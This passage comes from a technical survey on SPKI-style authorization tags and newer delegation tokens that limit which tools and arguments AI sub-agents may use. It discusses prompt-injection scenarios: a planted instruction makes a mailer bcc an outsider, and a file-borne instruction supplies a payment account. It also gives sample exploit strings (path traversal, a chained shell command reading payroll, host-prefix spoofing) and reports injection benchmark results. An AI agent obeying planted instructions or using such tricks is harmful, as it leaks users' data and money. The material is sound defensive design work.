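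The canonical form protects only the certificate. The reader's tool call will probably still be JSON, which the verifier must translate before comparing it with the tag. If the call contains two file paths under the same key, the verifier might check one while the tool opens the other. To prevent this, the verifier can write a new call from the values it checked and pass that to the tool instead of the original.

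The encoding also doesn't define what a permission means or limit what it can grant. A parser accepts a tag for a tool that doesn't exist, just as it accepts one for `read_file`. The tag `(tag (*))`, which grants every permission, takes only 12 bytes in canonical form.

Rivest and Eastlake list existing implementations in C, C++, Ruby and OCaml, including Libgcrypt, the GnuPG project's cryptographic library, and one for the Inferno operating system. They caution that some handle only part of the format, and they suggest that designers of new systems also consider JSON, XML and CBOR, a compact binary format. RFC 9804 is an informational document, not an internet standard. According to the IESG's *Document Action* (2025), the IETF steering group's approval announcement, no working group produced the RFC, and some fairly old specifications already used the format. The listed libraries read and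 write S-expressions, but anyone building SPKI certificates for agents would still have to supply the rules for checking them and a vocabulary of tags for the tools.

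## Describing tools and their arguments in an authorization tag

A verifier intersects the tags in a certificate chain to find out what the last key may do. SPKI defines intersection for any vocabulary, so a developer who invents a tag for a payment tool doesn't have to write code to combine payment tags. The developer still has to arrange each tag so that the general rules give the intended result, which is harder than it looks for the arguments of agents' tools.

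### How two tags intersect

Two strings intersect only if they are identical. Two lists intersect if their elements match one by one from the left, and if one list is longer, the longer list is the result. Ellison and colleagues illustrate this with FTP, an old protocol for transferring files:

```
(ftp (host ftp.clark.net))
(ftp (host ftp.clark.net) (dir /pub/cme))
```

The shorter tag permits every kind of access to every directory on the server. The longer one permits access only to /pub/cme and is the intersection of the two. The verifier treats the shorter list as if it ended with enough wildcards to match the longer one. A tag that omits a trailing argument therefore permits any value for it, and every element added to a tag has to restrict the permission.

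Four special forms stand for sets:

- `(*)` matches any string or list.
- `(* set read write)` matches any of the listed elements.
- `(* prefix /pub/)` matches any string that begins with /pub/.
- `(* range numeric ge "5" le "10")` matches any number from 5 to 10. Ranges can also be alphabetical, binary, or by time or date. Either limit may be missing, and `g` or `l` in place of `ge` or `le` excludes the limit itself.

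Ellison and colleagues give five examples, shown here without the outer word "tag":

| One tag | Other tag | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| `(ftp ftp.clark.net cme (* set read write))` | `(*)` | `(ftp ftp.clark.net cme (* set read write))` |
| `(* set read write (foo bla) delete)` | `(* set write read)` | `(* set read write)` |
| `(* set read write (foo bla) delete)` | `read` | `read` |
| `(* prefix http://www.clark.net/pub/)` | `(* prefix http://www.clark.net/pub/cme/html/)` | `(* prefix http://www.clark.net/pub/cme/html/)` |
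| `(* range numeric ge #30# le #39#)` | `#26#` | none |

These rules date from 1999. The 1998 draft that supplies the certificate syntax is less consistent. Ellison and colleagues state there that adding an element to a tag restricts the permission, but their intersection rules give no result for two different tags that contain no special forms. The two FTP tags would not combine under those rules, so a developer should use the 1999 rules.

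### Tags for the running example

The user's four permissions for the orchestrator could look like this:

```
(tool read_file (* prefix /data/))
(tool web_search)
(tool send_email (to "reports@example.com"))
(tool pay usd (* range numeric ge "0" le "100"))
```

The search tag has no arguments, so it permits any query. The email tag leaves the subject and body open. The payment tag includes the currency, since 100 could otherwise mean pounds. Its lower limit excludes negative amounts, which a payment service might process as transfers in the other direction. The range applies to each payment separately, because a limit on the total needs a running total kept outside the certificate.

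Suppose the orchestrator gives the reader this tag:

```
(tool (* set read_file list_files) (* prefix /data/sales/))
```

The verifier intersects it with the user's file tag one element at a time:

1. Both tags begin with `tool`.
2. The user's tag has `read_file`, which is in the orchestrator's set, so the result is `read_file`.
3. Every string that begins with /data/sales/ also begins with /data/, so the result is the longer prefix.

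The reader ends up with `(tool read_file (* prefix /data/sales/))`. It can't list files, because the orchestrator had no permission to do so.

For the mailer, the orchestrator might sign a tag that also fixes the subject line:

```
(tool send_email (to "reports@example.com") (subject "Sales report"))
```

The first three elements match the user's email tag. The user's tag has no fourth element, so the verifier assumes a wildcard there, and the result is the orchestrator's whole tag. Combining the orchestrator's tag with the user's file tag would fail because `send_email` doesn't match `read_file` in the second element, and one mismatch makes a whole list fail. In a set, the verifier drops only the members that match nothing.

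### A tag as a set of requests

Bandmann and Dam, in *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax*, give these rules a precise meaning. They treat a tag as the set of requests it permits and order tags by inclusion. For requests and tags without special forms, they write x ≤ y if y authorizes x, and define the relation in two steps:

- If x or y is a string, x ≤ y only if the two are identical.
- If both are lists, (x1 … xm) ≤ (y1 … yn) if m ≥ n and xi ≤ yi for every i from 1 to n.

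The condition m ≥ n means that longer lists are narrower. A special form represents several such tags, and a key may make a request if at least one of them authorizes it.

Two tags can overlap without either being wider than the other. In Bandmann and Dam's example, an admin in the finance unit asks to read a person's income. One tag lets admins from any unit read incomes. Another lets only finance admins access incomes, but they may write as well as read. Both tags authorize the request, but each also authorizes something the other doesn't. For the same reason, a harness can't always rank two sub-agents by how much they may do.

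The intersection of two tags is the most permissive tag that both authorize. A tag therefore authorizes a request exactly when their intersection equals the request, and a verifier that only checks whether the intersection is empty can approve too much. Suppose the reader has the tag `(tool list_files (* prefix /data/sales/))` and requests `(tool list_files)` without naming a folder. The two lists match up to the end of the shorter one, so their intersection is the reader's tag. That tag is narrower than the request, so the verifier should refuse. If it approved the request, a tool that defaults to the top of the disk would list every file on the computer.

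Wildcards at the end of a list raise a related problem. Ellison and colleagues treat `(dns)` and `(dns (*))` as equivalent, but under Bandmann and Dam's definition, `(dns (*))` requires at least one more element, so it doesn't cover the bare request `(dns)`. Two verifiers could disagree about whether an agent may omit an argument. A request format that always includes every argument, with an explicit value for "none", avoids this disagreement.

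### The cost of comparing tags

Bandmann and Dam found that straightforward implementations of intersection take time and memory that grow with the square of the tags' length. The simplest method expands every set into its alternatives. A tag with two units and two operations becomes four plain lists, and the program compares each of them with each list from the other tag. Each added set multiplies the number of lists, so a tag with three sets of ten options becomes 1,000 lists.

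A program can avoid the expansion by comparing the structure of the tags directly, but it may then miss matches. For example, `(a (* set b c))` and `(* set (a b) (a c))` permit the same requests. The program can determine that `(a b)` and `(a c)` both fit inside the first expression. In the other direction, it searches for a single member of the second expression that contains all of `(a (* set b c))` and finds none.

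Bandmann and Dam restrict the syntax so that no two lists in a set may begin with the same word. Each list then has at most one possible match in the other tag's set. They proved that the structural comparison misses nothing in this syntax. A program can compute an intersection in time proportional to n log n, where n is the combined length of the tags, with most of it spent sorting the sets. If the sets are already sorted, one pass is enough. Every example in the SPKI documents fits the restriction.

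They also state that any tag can take this form, but that isn't true when the permitted value of one argument depends on another. Suppose the user wants the sales report to go to Ana and the cost report to go to Ben:

```
(* set (send sales ana) (send costs ben))
```

Both lists begin with `send`. Merging them gives `(send (* set sales costs) (* set ana ben))`, which also lets the agent send the cost report to Ana. Using two certificates avoids this, because a key has all the permissions its certificates grant. The four tags of the running example couldn't share a set either, because they all begin with `tool`, but they satisfy the restriction if each has its own certificate.

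Checking a single tool call is fast with any method, because the request contains no sets. Bandmann and Dam were more concerned about software that compares two complex tags. A harness makes this kind of comparison whenever it checks a proposed certificate against the orchestrator's own permissions before signing. The difference in speed between methods would be negligible for tags as short as those in the running example, but it could matter for a certificate that lists thousands of files or customers.

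### Extra recipients and extra fields

Suppose a planted instruction persuades the mailer to send a copy of the report to an outsider. It could make either of these requests:

```
(tool send_email (to "reports@example.com" "eve@example.net"))
(tool send_email (to "reports@example.com") (bcc "eve@example.net"))
```

The user's tag authorizes both requests because each contains everything in the tag plus one more element, which SPKI's rule treats as a narrower case of what the user allowed. The rule works for FTP because naming a directory narrows access to a server. The verifier applies the same rule to email, even though an extra recipient widens what the email does.

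One repair is to define a strict format for requests. In their 1998 draft, Ellison and colleagues note that if an added field makes a tag invalid, no permission remains. A developer can define `to` as exactly one address and leave `bcc` out of the vocabulary, so that the verifier rejects both requests before comparing them with any tag. To allow emails to several people, the verifier can write a separate request for each recipient, including cc and bcc recipients, and send the message only if the agent's tags cover every request.

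A developer can also close a list by ending it with a marker, as in `(to "reports@example.com" (end))`. The verifier adds the same marker after the last address in every request. If the mailer adds Eve's address, that address appears where the tag has `(end)`, and the comparison fails. Addresses are strings and the marker is a list, so no address can match it. The outer list needs its own marker so that the comparison also fails if the mailer adds a bcc field.

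Without one of these repairs, upgrading a tool can expand what old certificates permit. If a new version of the email tool adds an argument for attachments, every existing tag that doesn't mention attachments permits any attachment.

### Closed argument lists

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes tokens for AI agents with the opposite default. A token maps each tool to a set of named arguments and a constraint on each. The email permission could be:

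```
"send_email": {
  "to":      {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "reports@example.com"},
  "subject": {"constraint_type": "wildcard"},
  "body":    {"constraint_type": "wildcard"}
}
```

Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, the verifier refuses a call that contains an argument the token doesn't name. It also refuses a call that omits a named one. Niyikiza kept this rule in the June 2026 revision of the draft. It produces quite different results from an SPKI tag if the verifier takes calls as they come, without the repairs above:

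| Call to the email tool | Does the SPKI tag permit it? | Does the token permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, subject and body, in that order | yes | yes |
| The same with a bcc field | yes | no |
| A second address in the "to" field | yes | no |
| The body before the recipient | no | yes |
| No subject | yes | no |

The closed list is safer for the many tools whose extra arguments can do harm. If a tool gains a new argument, tokens that already constrain the tool don't permit that argument. But a closed list doesn't allow optional arguments. An agent that may attach a file must supply the attachment argument even when there is nothing to attach, so the tool has to accept an empty value.

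The protection applies only when the token constrains at least one argument. A token with `"send_email": {}` permits any call to the tool, including one with a bcc field. An orchestrator that holds such a token can close the list of allowed arguments by adding constraints for its sub-agent. Every token further down the chain must then list exactly the same arguments. If a sub-agent's token listed an extra one, the sub-agent would have to include it in every call, and the parent's token would forbid those calls.

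SPKI could use closed lists too, as the marker shows, but developers have to remember to add them. For an orchestrator that writes tags during a task, it is better if the verifier supplies the protection by default.

### Argument order

An SPKI tag identifies arguments by position, so the verifier has to put the arguments of a JSON tool call in the tag's order before comparing them. If it keeps the model's order, it will refuse some legitimate calls.

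Mixing up two arguments of the same kind is more dangerous. Consider this tag for a tool that copies files:

```
(tool copy_file (* prefix /data/) (* prefix /reports/))
```

The agent may copy data into the reports folder if the source comes first, but it may overwrite the data with files from that folder if the destination comes first. Labels such as `(from ...)` and `(to ...)` prevent this confusion because a source can then never match a destination. The verifier should take both the labels and their order from the tool's definition. In the March version of the draft, Niyikiza recommends including a version number or a hash in the tool's name so that everyone in the chain refers to the same definition. SPKI tags could do the same.

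An argument's position also determines whether a tag can omit it, since Ellison and colleagues allow omissions only at the end. If a payment request lists the payee before the amount, a tag that restricts only the amount needs `(*)` in the payee's place.

### File paths and web addresses

A tag that uses the prefix form to permit paths beginning with `/data/` also permits `/data/../etc/passwd`, because the prefix form only compares text. The operating system resolves `..` to the folder above, so this path leads out of `/data/` to a system file that lists user accounts.

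The verifier can prevent this by normalizing paths, resolving `..` and similar shortcuts before it compares the paths. It must also normalize the tags before intersecting them. Suppose the orchestrator signs a certificate for the prefix `/data/../etc/`. That prefix begins with `/data/`, so intersecting it with the user's tag leaves it unchanged. If the verifier normalized only the result, it would get `/etc/`, and the reader could open files there. It is simpler to reject any tag that contains `..`, which no legitimate certificate needs.

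Normalizing the text of a path doesn't catch links. If /data/latest is a link to a folder elsewhere on the disk, every path through it still appears to be inside /data/. Only the tool or the operating system can determine where the file is. Niyikiza leaves this task to the tool, since a token authorizes a call and the tool finds the resource. A file tool for agents should check the location of the file it has opened, or run where the operating system hides everything outside /data/.

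The final slash also matters, because a tag with the prefix `/data` covers `/database/` too. An example path constraint in Niyikiza's March draft has this weakness, since it requires only that the normalized path begin with the permitted root. The June version compares whole folder names instead. The March draft also uses the pattern `/data/*` in a sample token and describes it as covering everything under `/data`. The draft defines the asterisk as not matching a slash, so the pattern covers files directly in `/data/` but none in its subfolders. The June version drops patterns from the basic constraint types, and none of the nine that remain can describe a folder. A developer has to add an extension for that, and verifiers that don't recognize it must refuse the call. SPKI's prefix form is more convenient for describing folders, provided the verifier normalizes paths.

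Prefixes are riskier for web addresses because `https://example.com` is also the beginning of `https://example.com.attacker.net/`, which belongs to somebody else. The developer should put the host and the path in separate elements.

SPKI lists can represent file paths and web hosts without prefixes. `(path data sales)` covers `(path data sales q1.csv)`, because the longer list is narrower, but it doesn't match `(path database)`. Web hosts work the same way if the developer reverses the parts of the name, so `(host com example)` covers `(host com example www)`. The open list is an advantage in hierarchies like these, where each added element narrows the permission.

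### Everything except one folder

A user may want to let the orchestrator read all of /data/ except /data/payroll/. SPKI has no form for exceptions, and adding negation would cause the logical trouble that Howell and Kotz identified. The usual solution is to list what the agent may read:

```
(tool read_file (* set (* prefix /data/sales/) (* prefix /data/costs/)))
```

For text, two ranges can produce the effect of an exception:

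```
(* set (* range alpha ge /data/ l /data/payroll/)
       (* range alpha ge /data/payroll0 l /data0))
```

In ASCII, the standard code for English letters and symbols, the character after the slash is 0, so every string that begins with `/data/payroll/` falls in the gap between the two ranges. This works only if the verifier sorts strings byte by byte, and few users would see what the ranges mean.

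Tokens in Niyikiza's draft can exclude values directly with a constraint called `not_one_of`. A sub-agent's token may add to the excluded values but can't remove any. The June version drops a more general form of negation that the March version had.

Listing the permitted folders is still safer than permitting everything except payroll. If somebody creates `/data/medical/` tomorrow, an agent with the list can't read it, but an agent with the payroll exception can. A verifier that doesn't normalize paths will refuse `/data//sales/q1.csv` under the list, which is only a nuisance, but will accept `/data//payroll/may.csv` under the exception.

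### Tools too broad to describe

The tag `(tool shell)` grants broader authority than `(tool web_search)`, even though each names a single tool, because a shell can read files, send email, install software and connect to other computers.

Restricting the text of the command helps little. The tag `(tool shell (* prefix "git "))` is meant to allow only git, a program that tracks changes to code, but it also allows `git status; cat /data/payroll/may.csv`, which runs git and then prints a payroll file. The harness can prevent this by starting git directly and passing each argument as a separate string, so that the semicolon has no special meaning. Even then, the agent can supply settings on the command line that make git run other programs.

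A browser tool is harder still to describe, because the effect of clicking a button or typing in a box depends on the page. A tag could limit the browser to one webmail site, but the agent could still write to anyone from that site. The verifier receives a click at a screen position and can't reliably determine who will receive the message.

The best fix is to offer narrower tools, such as `git_status`, which needs no arguments, or `send_email`, which has a recipient that a verifier can check. But developers have to build and maintain these tools, and agents have shells because they often need to do something nobody planned for, which they can't do with only a fixed set of narrow tools.

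For such work, the harness can run the shell in a sandbox and put the sandbox's name in the tag, as in `(tool shell sales-read-only)`. The harness would start each command in an environment that contains only the sales folder, is read-only and has no network connection. The operating system enforces these limits, and the certificate specifies which sandbox the agent may use. SPKI can't determine from the names whether one sandbox is stricter than another, so the user has to list all the acceptable names in a set to let the orchestrator choose a stricter one for its sub-agents.

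An agent can do harm even with a narrow tool. The search tag lets the orchestrator send any query to an outside company, including one that contains figures from a confidential file. Niyikiza lists misuse within the permitted arguments among the threats that the tokens don't prevent. A verifier could accept only queries from a fixed list, but then the orchestrator could hardly do research.

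## Present-day agent tokens that work on the same principle

Few people adopted SPKI certificates, but designers have kept returning to the idea that the holder of a permission can pass on part of it without asking whoever granted it. Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN applied it to online services in general. In 2026, several authors proposed tokens specifically for AI agents. These tokens do the same job as SPKI certificates in newer formats.

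### Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon uses keyed hashes instead of signatures. A keyed hash is a short number computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody can compute it without the key. Suppose the file server gives the orchestrator a macaroon for reading files under /data/. The server hashes the macaroon's identifier with a secret key K and attaches the result, h0. The orchestrator can then add conditions for the reader, using each hash as the key for the next one:

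```
h0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
h1 = HMAC(h0, "folder is /data/sales/")
h2 = HMAC(h1, "before 11:00")
```

HMAC is the standard keyed hash function. The orchestrator gives the reader the identifier, both conditions and h2, but not h0 or h1. The reader can add a third condition but can't remove one, because it can't work back from h2 to h1. The server knows K, so it can recompute the hashes and then check that every condition holds.

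As in SPKI, the holder narrows the permission without contacting the server. But every verifier needs K, and *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, objects that any verifier could therefore forge macaroons. A macaroon also isn't tied to its holder's key, so anyone who copies it can use it. This is a serious weakness for agents, because their tokens may pass through model contexts, tool results and messages to other agents.

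Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, uses public-key signatures, so a verifier can check a token without being able to create one. The issuer signs the token's first block together with a new public key and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes another block, adds another new public key, signs both, and passes on the token with only the newest private key. These keys exist only for that token and don't identify the agents, so a thief who copies everything the holder received can usually use the token.

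A Biscuit block can contain rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives conclusions from facts. For example, `check if budget($b), $b <= 50` accepts a request only if its budget is at most 50. The checks in every block must pass. Datalog can express conditions that SPKI tags can't, such as allowing a tool only if the delegator belongs to a certain organization. But the verifier has to run a logic engine, which an attacker could overload with a complicated token. Prakash caps the evaluation at 1,000 iterations.

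UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) resembles SPKI most closely. Each token is a signed grant from one key to another, and the tokens form a chain back to the owner of the resource. Prakash lists four drawbacks. UCAN refers to keys by decentralized identifiers, many of which depend on a blockchain. Its tokens grow with the square of the chain's length because they contain their parents. Its software is written mainly in JavaScript and closely tied to decentralized storage services. Its permissions are plain strings such as `file/read`, which can't express conditions such as a budget. The first two drawbacks are avoidable, because the common `did:key` identifier is just an encoded public key and newer versions of UCAN refer to parent tokens by their hashes.

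### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's tokens, which introduced the closed argument lists, build on OAuth, the framework that lets an application use someone's account with another service. In OAuth, an authorization server issues access tokens to applications. In Niyikiza's design, the server issues only the first token, to the orchestrator, which then derives tokens for its sub-agents by itself. Most of the fields match SPKI's five:

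| SPKI field | Field in the token | Difference from SPKI |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `iss` | the server's web address in the first token, a hash of the signing key in the others |
| Subject | `cnf` | always a public key, never a local name |
| Delegation flag | `del_depth`, `del_max_depth` | numbers that limit the length of the chain |
| Tag | `authorization_details` | one token can cover several tools |
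| Validity dates | `iat`, `exp` | every token must have an end date |
| none | `jti` | a unique identifier for the token |
| none | `par_hash` | a hash of the parent token |

The orchestrator's token for the mailer might read:

```
{
  "jti": "(a unique identifier)",
  "iss": "(hash of O)",
  "iat": 1796637600,
  "exp": 1796641200,
  "cnf": {"jwk": "(the mailer's public key)"},
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 1,
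  "par_hash": "(hash of the orchestrator's token)",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {"send_email": {
      "to":      {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "reports@example.com"},
      "subject": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Sales report"},
      "body":    {"constraint_type": "wildcard"}
    }}
  }]
}
```

The two times are written in seconds since 1970 and stand for 10:00 and 11:00 on December 7, 2026. Because both depth fields are 1, the mailer can't delegate further.

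The parent hash closes a gap in SPKI, where the excess permission in an overly broad certificate can take effect later if the user widens the orchestrator's own permission. A token with a parent hash is valid only under the exact token the orchestrator derived it from, so a new grant to the orchestrator has no effect on the reader. Niyikiza's main concern is an orchestrator that uses one key for two tasks. Without the hash, a sub-agent could present a token from the first task as part of the second. The sub-agent might gain no extra permission, but the log would show the wrong task, and the user's approval of the second task would seem to cover the call. However, whenever the server renews the orchestrator's token, the orchestrator has to issue new tokens to all its sub-agents.

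The mailer proves that it holds the right key by signing a short statement for each call. The statement contains the token's identifier, the name of the tool, all the arguments, the time and a new random identifier. A thief who copies the token can't sign such a statement, and nobody can change the recipient of an email without invalidating the signature. Someone who intercepts the statement could still repeat the same call for about a minute, since Niyikiza recommends accepting times up to 30 seconds off in either direction. For payments, emails and other calls that shouldn't happen twice, the verifier must therefore record the random identifiers it has already accepted.

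The verifier can check a chain offline, with only the authorization server's public key:

1. It checks that the tokens are not too large and that none appears twice. Niyikiza recommends limits of 64 KB per token and 256 KB per chain.
2. It checks the first token's signature with the server's key.
3. It checks each later token's signature with the key named in the parent, then the parent hash, depth and dates.
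4. It checks that each token allows no tool or argument value that its parent forbids.
5. It compares the call with the last token.
6. It checks the agent's signed statement about the call.

If any step fails, the verifier refuses the call. As with other JWTs, it checks each signature before interpreting the rest of that token.

At step 4, the verifier can reject a grant even though it is narrower than its parent. Suppose the user's token lets the orchestrator read every file except `/data/payroll.csv`, and the orchestrator wants to limit the reader to `/data/sales.csv`. Under Niyikiza's rules, a token can specify a single exact value only if its parent has the same value, a range, a list of allowed values or a wildcard. The user's token has a list of excluded values, so the verifier rejects the chain. The issuer can avoid this by putting the exclusion inside a constraint called `all`, to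 which later tokens may add conditions.

Niyikiza considers these comparison rules the novel part of the design. An automated search for errors, covering up to eight constraints and eight values, has found none so far, but the formal verification is unfinished. Each token is typically 1 to 4 KB. Since many web servers cap request headers at 4 to 8 KB, Niyikiza advises sending chains in the request body.

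### Related drafts by Asor and Hassan

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) uses the same parent hash and depth fields. Asor intends the two drafts to converge and names SPKI as an ancestor of the design. Its distinctive feature is that when the orchestrator creates a token for another agent, its software intersects the requested permissions with the orchestrator's own and signs only the result. If the orchestrator requests 200 dollars for the mailer but has only 100, the mailer's token allows 100. The verifier still checks every token, in case an agent used different software, and refuses the chain if any token grants more than its parent.

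Asor proves possession of the key with DPoP, an existing OAuth method. Niyikiza points out that a DPoP proof covers the HTTP method and web address of a request but not the arguments of a tool call. Many tools share one address, so DPoP gives less protection against someone who alters a call on its way to the verifier.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) covers delegation chains that cross company boundaries. For example, a person asks an assistant to rent a car, the assistant hires another company's booking agent, and the rental service has to decide whether to trust a request from an agent it has never dealt with. Besides permissions, Hassan's chains contain "floors", minimum conditions such as a customer account at least two years old. Each delegator can raise a floor but not lower it. A trusted party, such as a phone company, signs a yes-or-no answer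 on whether the customer meets the condition, so the rental service never learns the account's actual age.

Hassan's permissions are plain strings that verifiers compare byte by byte, without wildcards or prefixes. This leaves verifiers little room to disagree, but an orchestrator with permission for "files under /data/" can't pass on "files under /data/sales/" unless the user has also granted that string.

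Chains can also limit an agent to reading. By default, the verifier classifies requests by their HTTP method and treats every POST request as a consequential action. In a catalogue of telephone-network services, Hassan found that 57 of 138 POST operations had names suggesting they only read data. A read-only agent couldn't use any of those 57 unless the service's owner published a signed list reclassifying them.

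### Systems tested with agents and attacks

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system that authorizes each tool call separately instead of giving an agent standing permission to use its tools. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine checks it against a developer's rules and issues a short-lived token for that action. A gateway in front of the tool then checks the token.

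The policy engine also checks where important arguments came from. If a planted instruction in a file supplies the account number for a payment, the engine blocks the payment because the number appears only in untrusted text. If the user supplied the same number, the engine can allow the payment. An SPKI tag can restrict the acceptable account numbers, but the verifier has no record of where the model got the number.

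Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks with planted instructions, using two older OpenAI models:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in success on attack-free tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
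| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

The reductions are large, though each figure comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo rules before the runs, using the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions. They didn't tailor the rules to particular attacks, but a developer can't prepare as well for users who make unexpected requests. Some attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o because the rules didn't cover the argument the attacker changed.

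These benchmarks don't test delegation, so Suresh and Gao used small constructed scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in another session. A delegated token in AgentCap must keep the same action and resource as the original. The delegating agent can reduce only the number of calls, the lifetime and the remaining delegation depth. An orchestrator with a token for /data/ therefore can't derive one for just the sales folder, which is the kind of narrowing that matters most for least privilege.

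Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol uses Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens. The token is an ordinary JWT for a single grant and a Biscuit token for longer chains. Each delegator in a chain adds a signed block with narrower permissions and a written reason for the delegation. After finishing the work, the agent that did it can add a block recording the result and the cost. By default nobody else confirms this record, so a dishonest agent can sign a false one.

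Both systems check tokens quickly:

| Measurement | AgentCap | Agent Identity Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Token size | not reported | 356 bytes for a JWT, 2.2 to 2.4 KB for a chain with five delegations |
| Checking one token | 0.08 ms | 0.05 to 0.19 ms for a JWT |
| Checking a chain | 0.15 ms for three levels | 0.45 to 0.75 ms for five delegations |

In a test with a real model and two agents, Prakash's protocol took 2.35 milliseconds of the 2.75-second total, or 0.086 percent. All the measurements come from one computer, but even a much slower check would take little time compared with the model.

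The protocol also stopped all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, which ran six scripted attacks 100 times each. Plain JWTs stopped 400. In one of the two scripted attacks that plain JWTs missed, an agent left the reason for a delegation blank, which only Prakash's protocol forbids. An agent that wrote a misleading reason would have passed. The test is good evidence that the software enforces its rules, but little evidence of how well the protocol would withstand an inventive attacker.

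### Trimming or refusing an over-wide grant

If a certificate grants more than its issuer has, an SPKI verifier trims it to the issuer's limits and carries on. Niyikiza, Asor and Hassan have the verifier refuse the whole chain. Suppose the orchestrator may read files under /data/ until 17:00, and the reader makes a request at 10:30:

| Orchestrator's grant to the reader | File requested | Trimming | Refusal |
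|---|---|---|---|
| /data/sales/ until 11:00 | sales figures | allowed | allowed |
| any file until 11:00 | sales figures | allowed | refused |
| any file until 11:00 | tax return outside /data/ | refused | refused |
| /data/sales/ until 20:00 | sales figures | allowed | refused |

The same difference arises further up a chain. In one of Hassan's test cases, the first grant covers reading bookings, the second adds creating them, and the third covers only reading. Hassan requires the verifier to reject this chain, although the last agent asks only for what the first grant allowed and an SPKI verifier would accept it.

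Neither method lets the reader exceed the orchestrator's limits, so refusal doesn't reduce the maximum permission the reader can have. Nor does it stop an over-wide grant from taking effect later. Without a parent hash, a refusing verifier would reject the reader's grant at first but accept it once the user had widened the orchestrator's permission.

Trimming is easier to get right in one respect. The verifier can check a call against every grant in the chain and allow it only if all of them do, without working out whether one grant is narrower than another. In Niyikiza's procedure, the verifier checks the call only against the last token and relies on step 4 to ensure that this token is no wider than the others. A mistake in step 4's comparison rules could therefore let a sub-agent exceed its parent's permissions. A cautious verifier would refuse chains that widen permissions and also check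 the call against every token.

Refusal makes mistakes easier to notice, because the reader's first call fails while the orchestrator is probably still running and can issue a better token. With trimming, the reader may work for hours before it requests a file that its certificate appears to allow but the verifier refuses. But refusal also turns harmless slips into failures. If an orchestrator writes 20:00 instead of 17:00, the reader and every agent below it can do nothing. Asor's method of trimming before signing prevents most such failures.

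The agent can correct a mistake more easily if it knows why a request was refused. Hassan forbids the verifier from giving the reason, since an attacker could use the answers to learn what a valid chain looks like. Suresh and Gao's design returns the reason to the agent so that it can try something else. For sub-agents inside one harness, a reasonable compromise is to record the reason in a log that the user and the harness can read, and give outside callers only a plain refusal.

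An over-wide grant can also be a sign that someone has manipulated the orchestrator. A verifier that refuses the grant records a failed request, but one that trims it must explicitly log the excess, or the evidence is lost. Asor's software could lose the evidence even earlier, because the excessive request never leaves the orchestrator's machine. AgentCap responds to such signs by lowering an agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30 percent of its current value after every refusal or other anomaly. After two anomalies the agent can no longer write, and after three it loses all its permissions. In a system like this, the penalty for an over-wide grant should fall on the agent that signed it. Otherwise, the reader could lose its permissions because of the orchestrator's mistake.

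Neither method detects an orchestrator that passes all four of its permissions to the reader, because no grant then exceeds its parent.

### Asking a server for each grant

The main alternative is to involve an authorization server in every delegation. Under OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, the orchestrator sends its token to the server and asks for one that covers only the sales folder. The server applies its current rules and issues the new token, which the orchestrator gives to the reader.

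Every grant goes through the server, including those that no agent ever uses, so the server can refuse one if the user has changed their mind, or detect that an orchestrator always passes on all of its authority. The tools need to check only one token, which doesn't show them who delegated to whom, whereas anyone who receives one of Niyikiza's chains can read its whole structure. Prakash, who proposes a rival design, still considers OAuth the better choice for giving people access to services within one organization, because the software is mature and developers know it well.

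Niyikiza objects that the orchestrator has to reach the server at every step, so delegation stops when the server is down. Asor adds that an exchanged token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but the standard treats the list as history and doesn't have verifiers enforce it. Asor's objection is weaker than it sounds, because the server already enforced the limits when it issued the token, and a verifier in Niyikiza's design trusts the same kind of server to issue the first token. The delay from contacting the server is rarely decisive either. The two model calls in Prakash's test took 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and a request to a nearby server usually takes a small fraction of that. Prakash has not yet compared the protocol with a working OAuth server.

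The case for offline tokens is strongest when agents belong to different companies, which may not share a server, or when connections are unreliable. In the running example, all the agents run in one harness, which is present whenever the orchestrator delegates, so it could do the server's job. Asor accepts this point, describing offline chains and an online server as two halves of one design and the extra fields as redundant when a server takes part in every step. Sweeney's draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) covers the online half.

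Other proposals keep OAuth but record more about the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users issue agents credentials that identify the user and the AI system and list each permission with the context in which it applies. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifiable record of each delegation to the access token. A server still can't determine from these records which files the reader needs. Unless somebody has written a rule for it to apply, the server depends on the orchestrator's request, just as a certificate depends on the orchestrator's signature.

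### Standards and adoption

The drafts by Niyikiza, Asor, Hassan, Sweeney, and Liu and colleagues are individual submissions, as their file names show. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and authors choose the "standards track" label at the top. A draft gains standing when a working group adopts it, and its file name then begins with "draft-ietf" instead of "draft-" and an author's name. Niyikiza's current version expires on December 17, 2026. The OAuth working group has adopted a draft on carrying identity and authorization from one organization to another, but according to Asor it deliberately leaves out chained attenuation.

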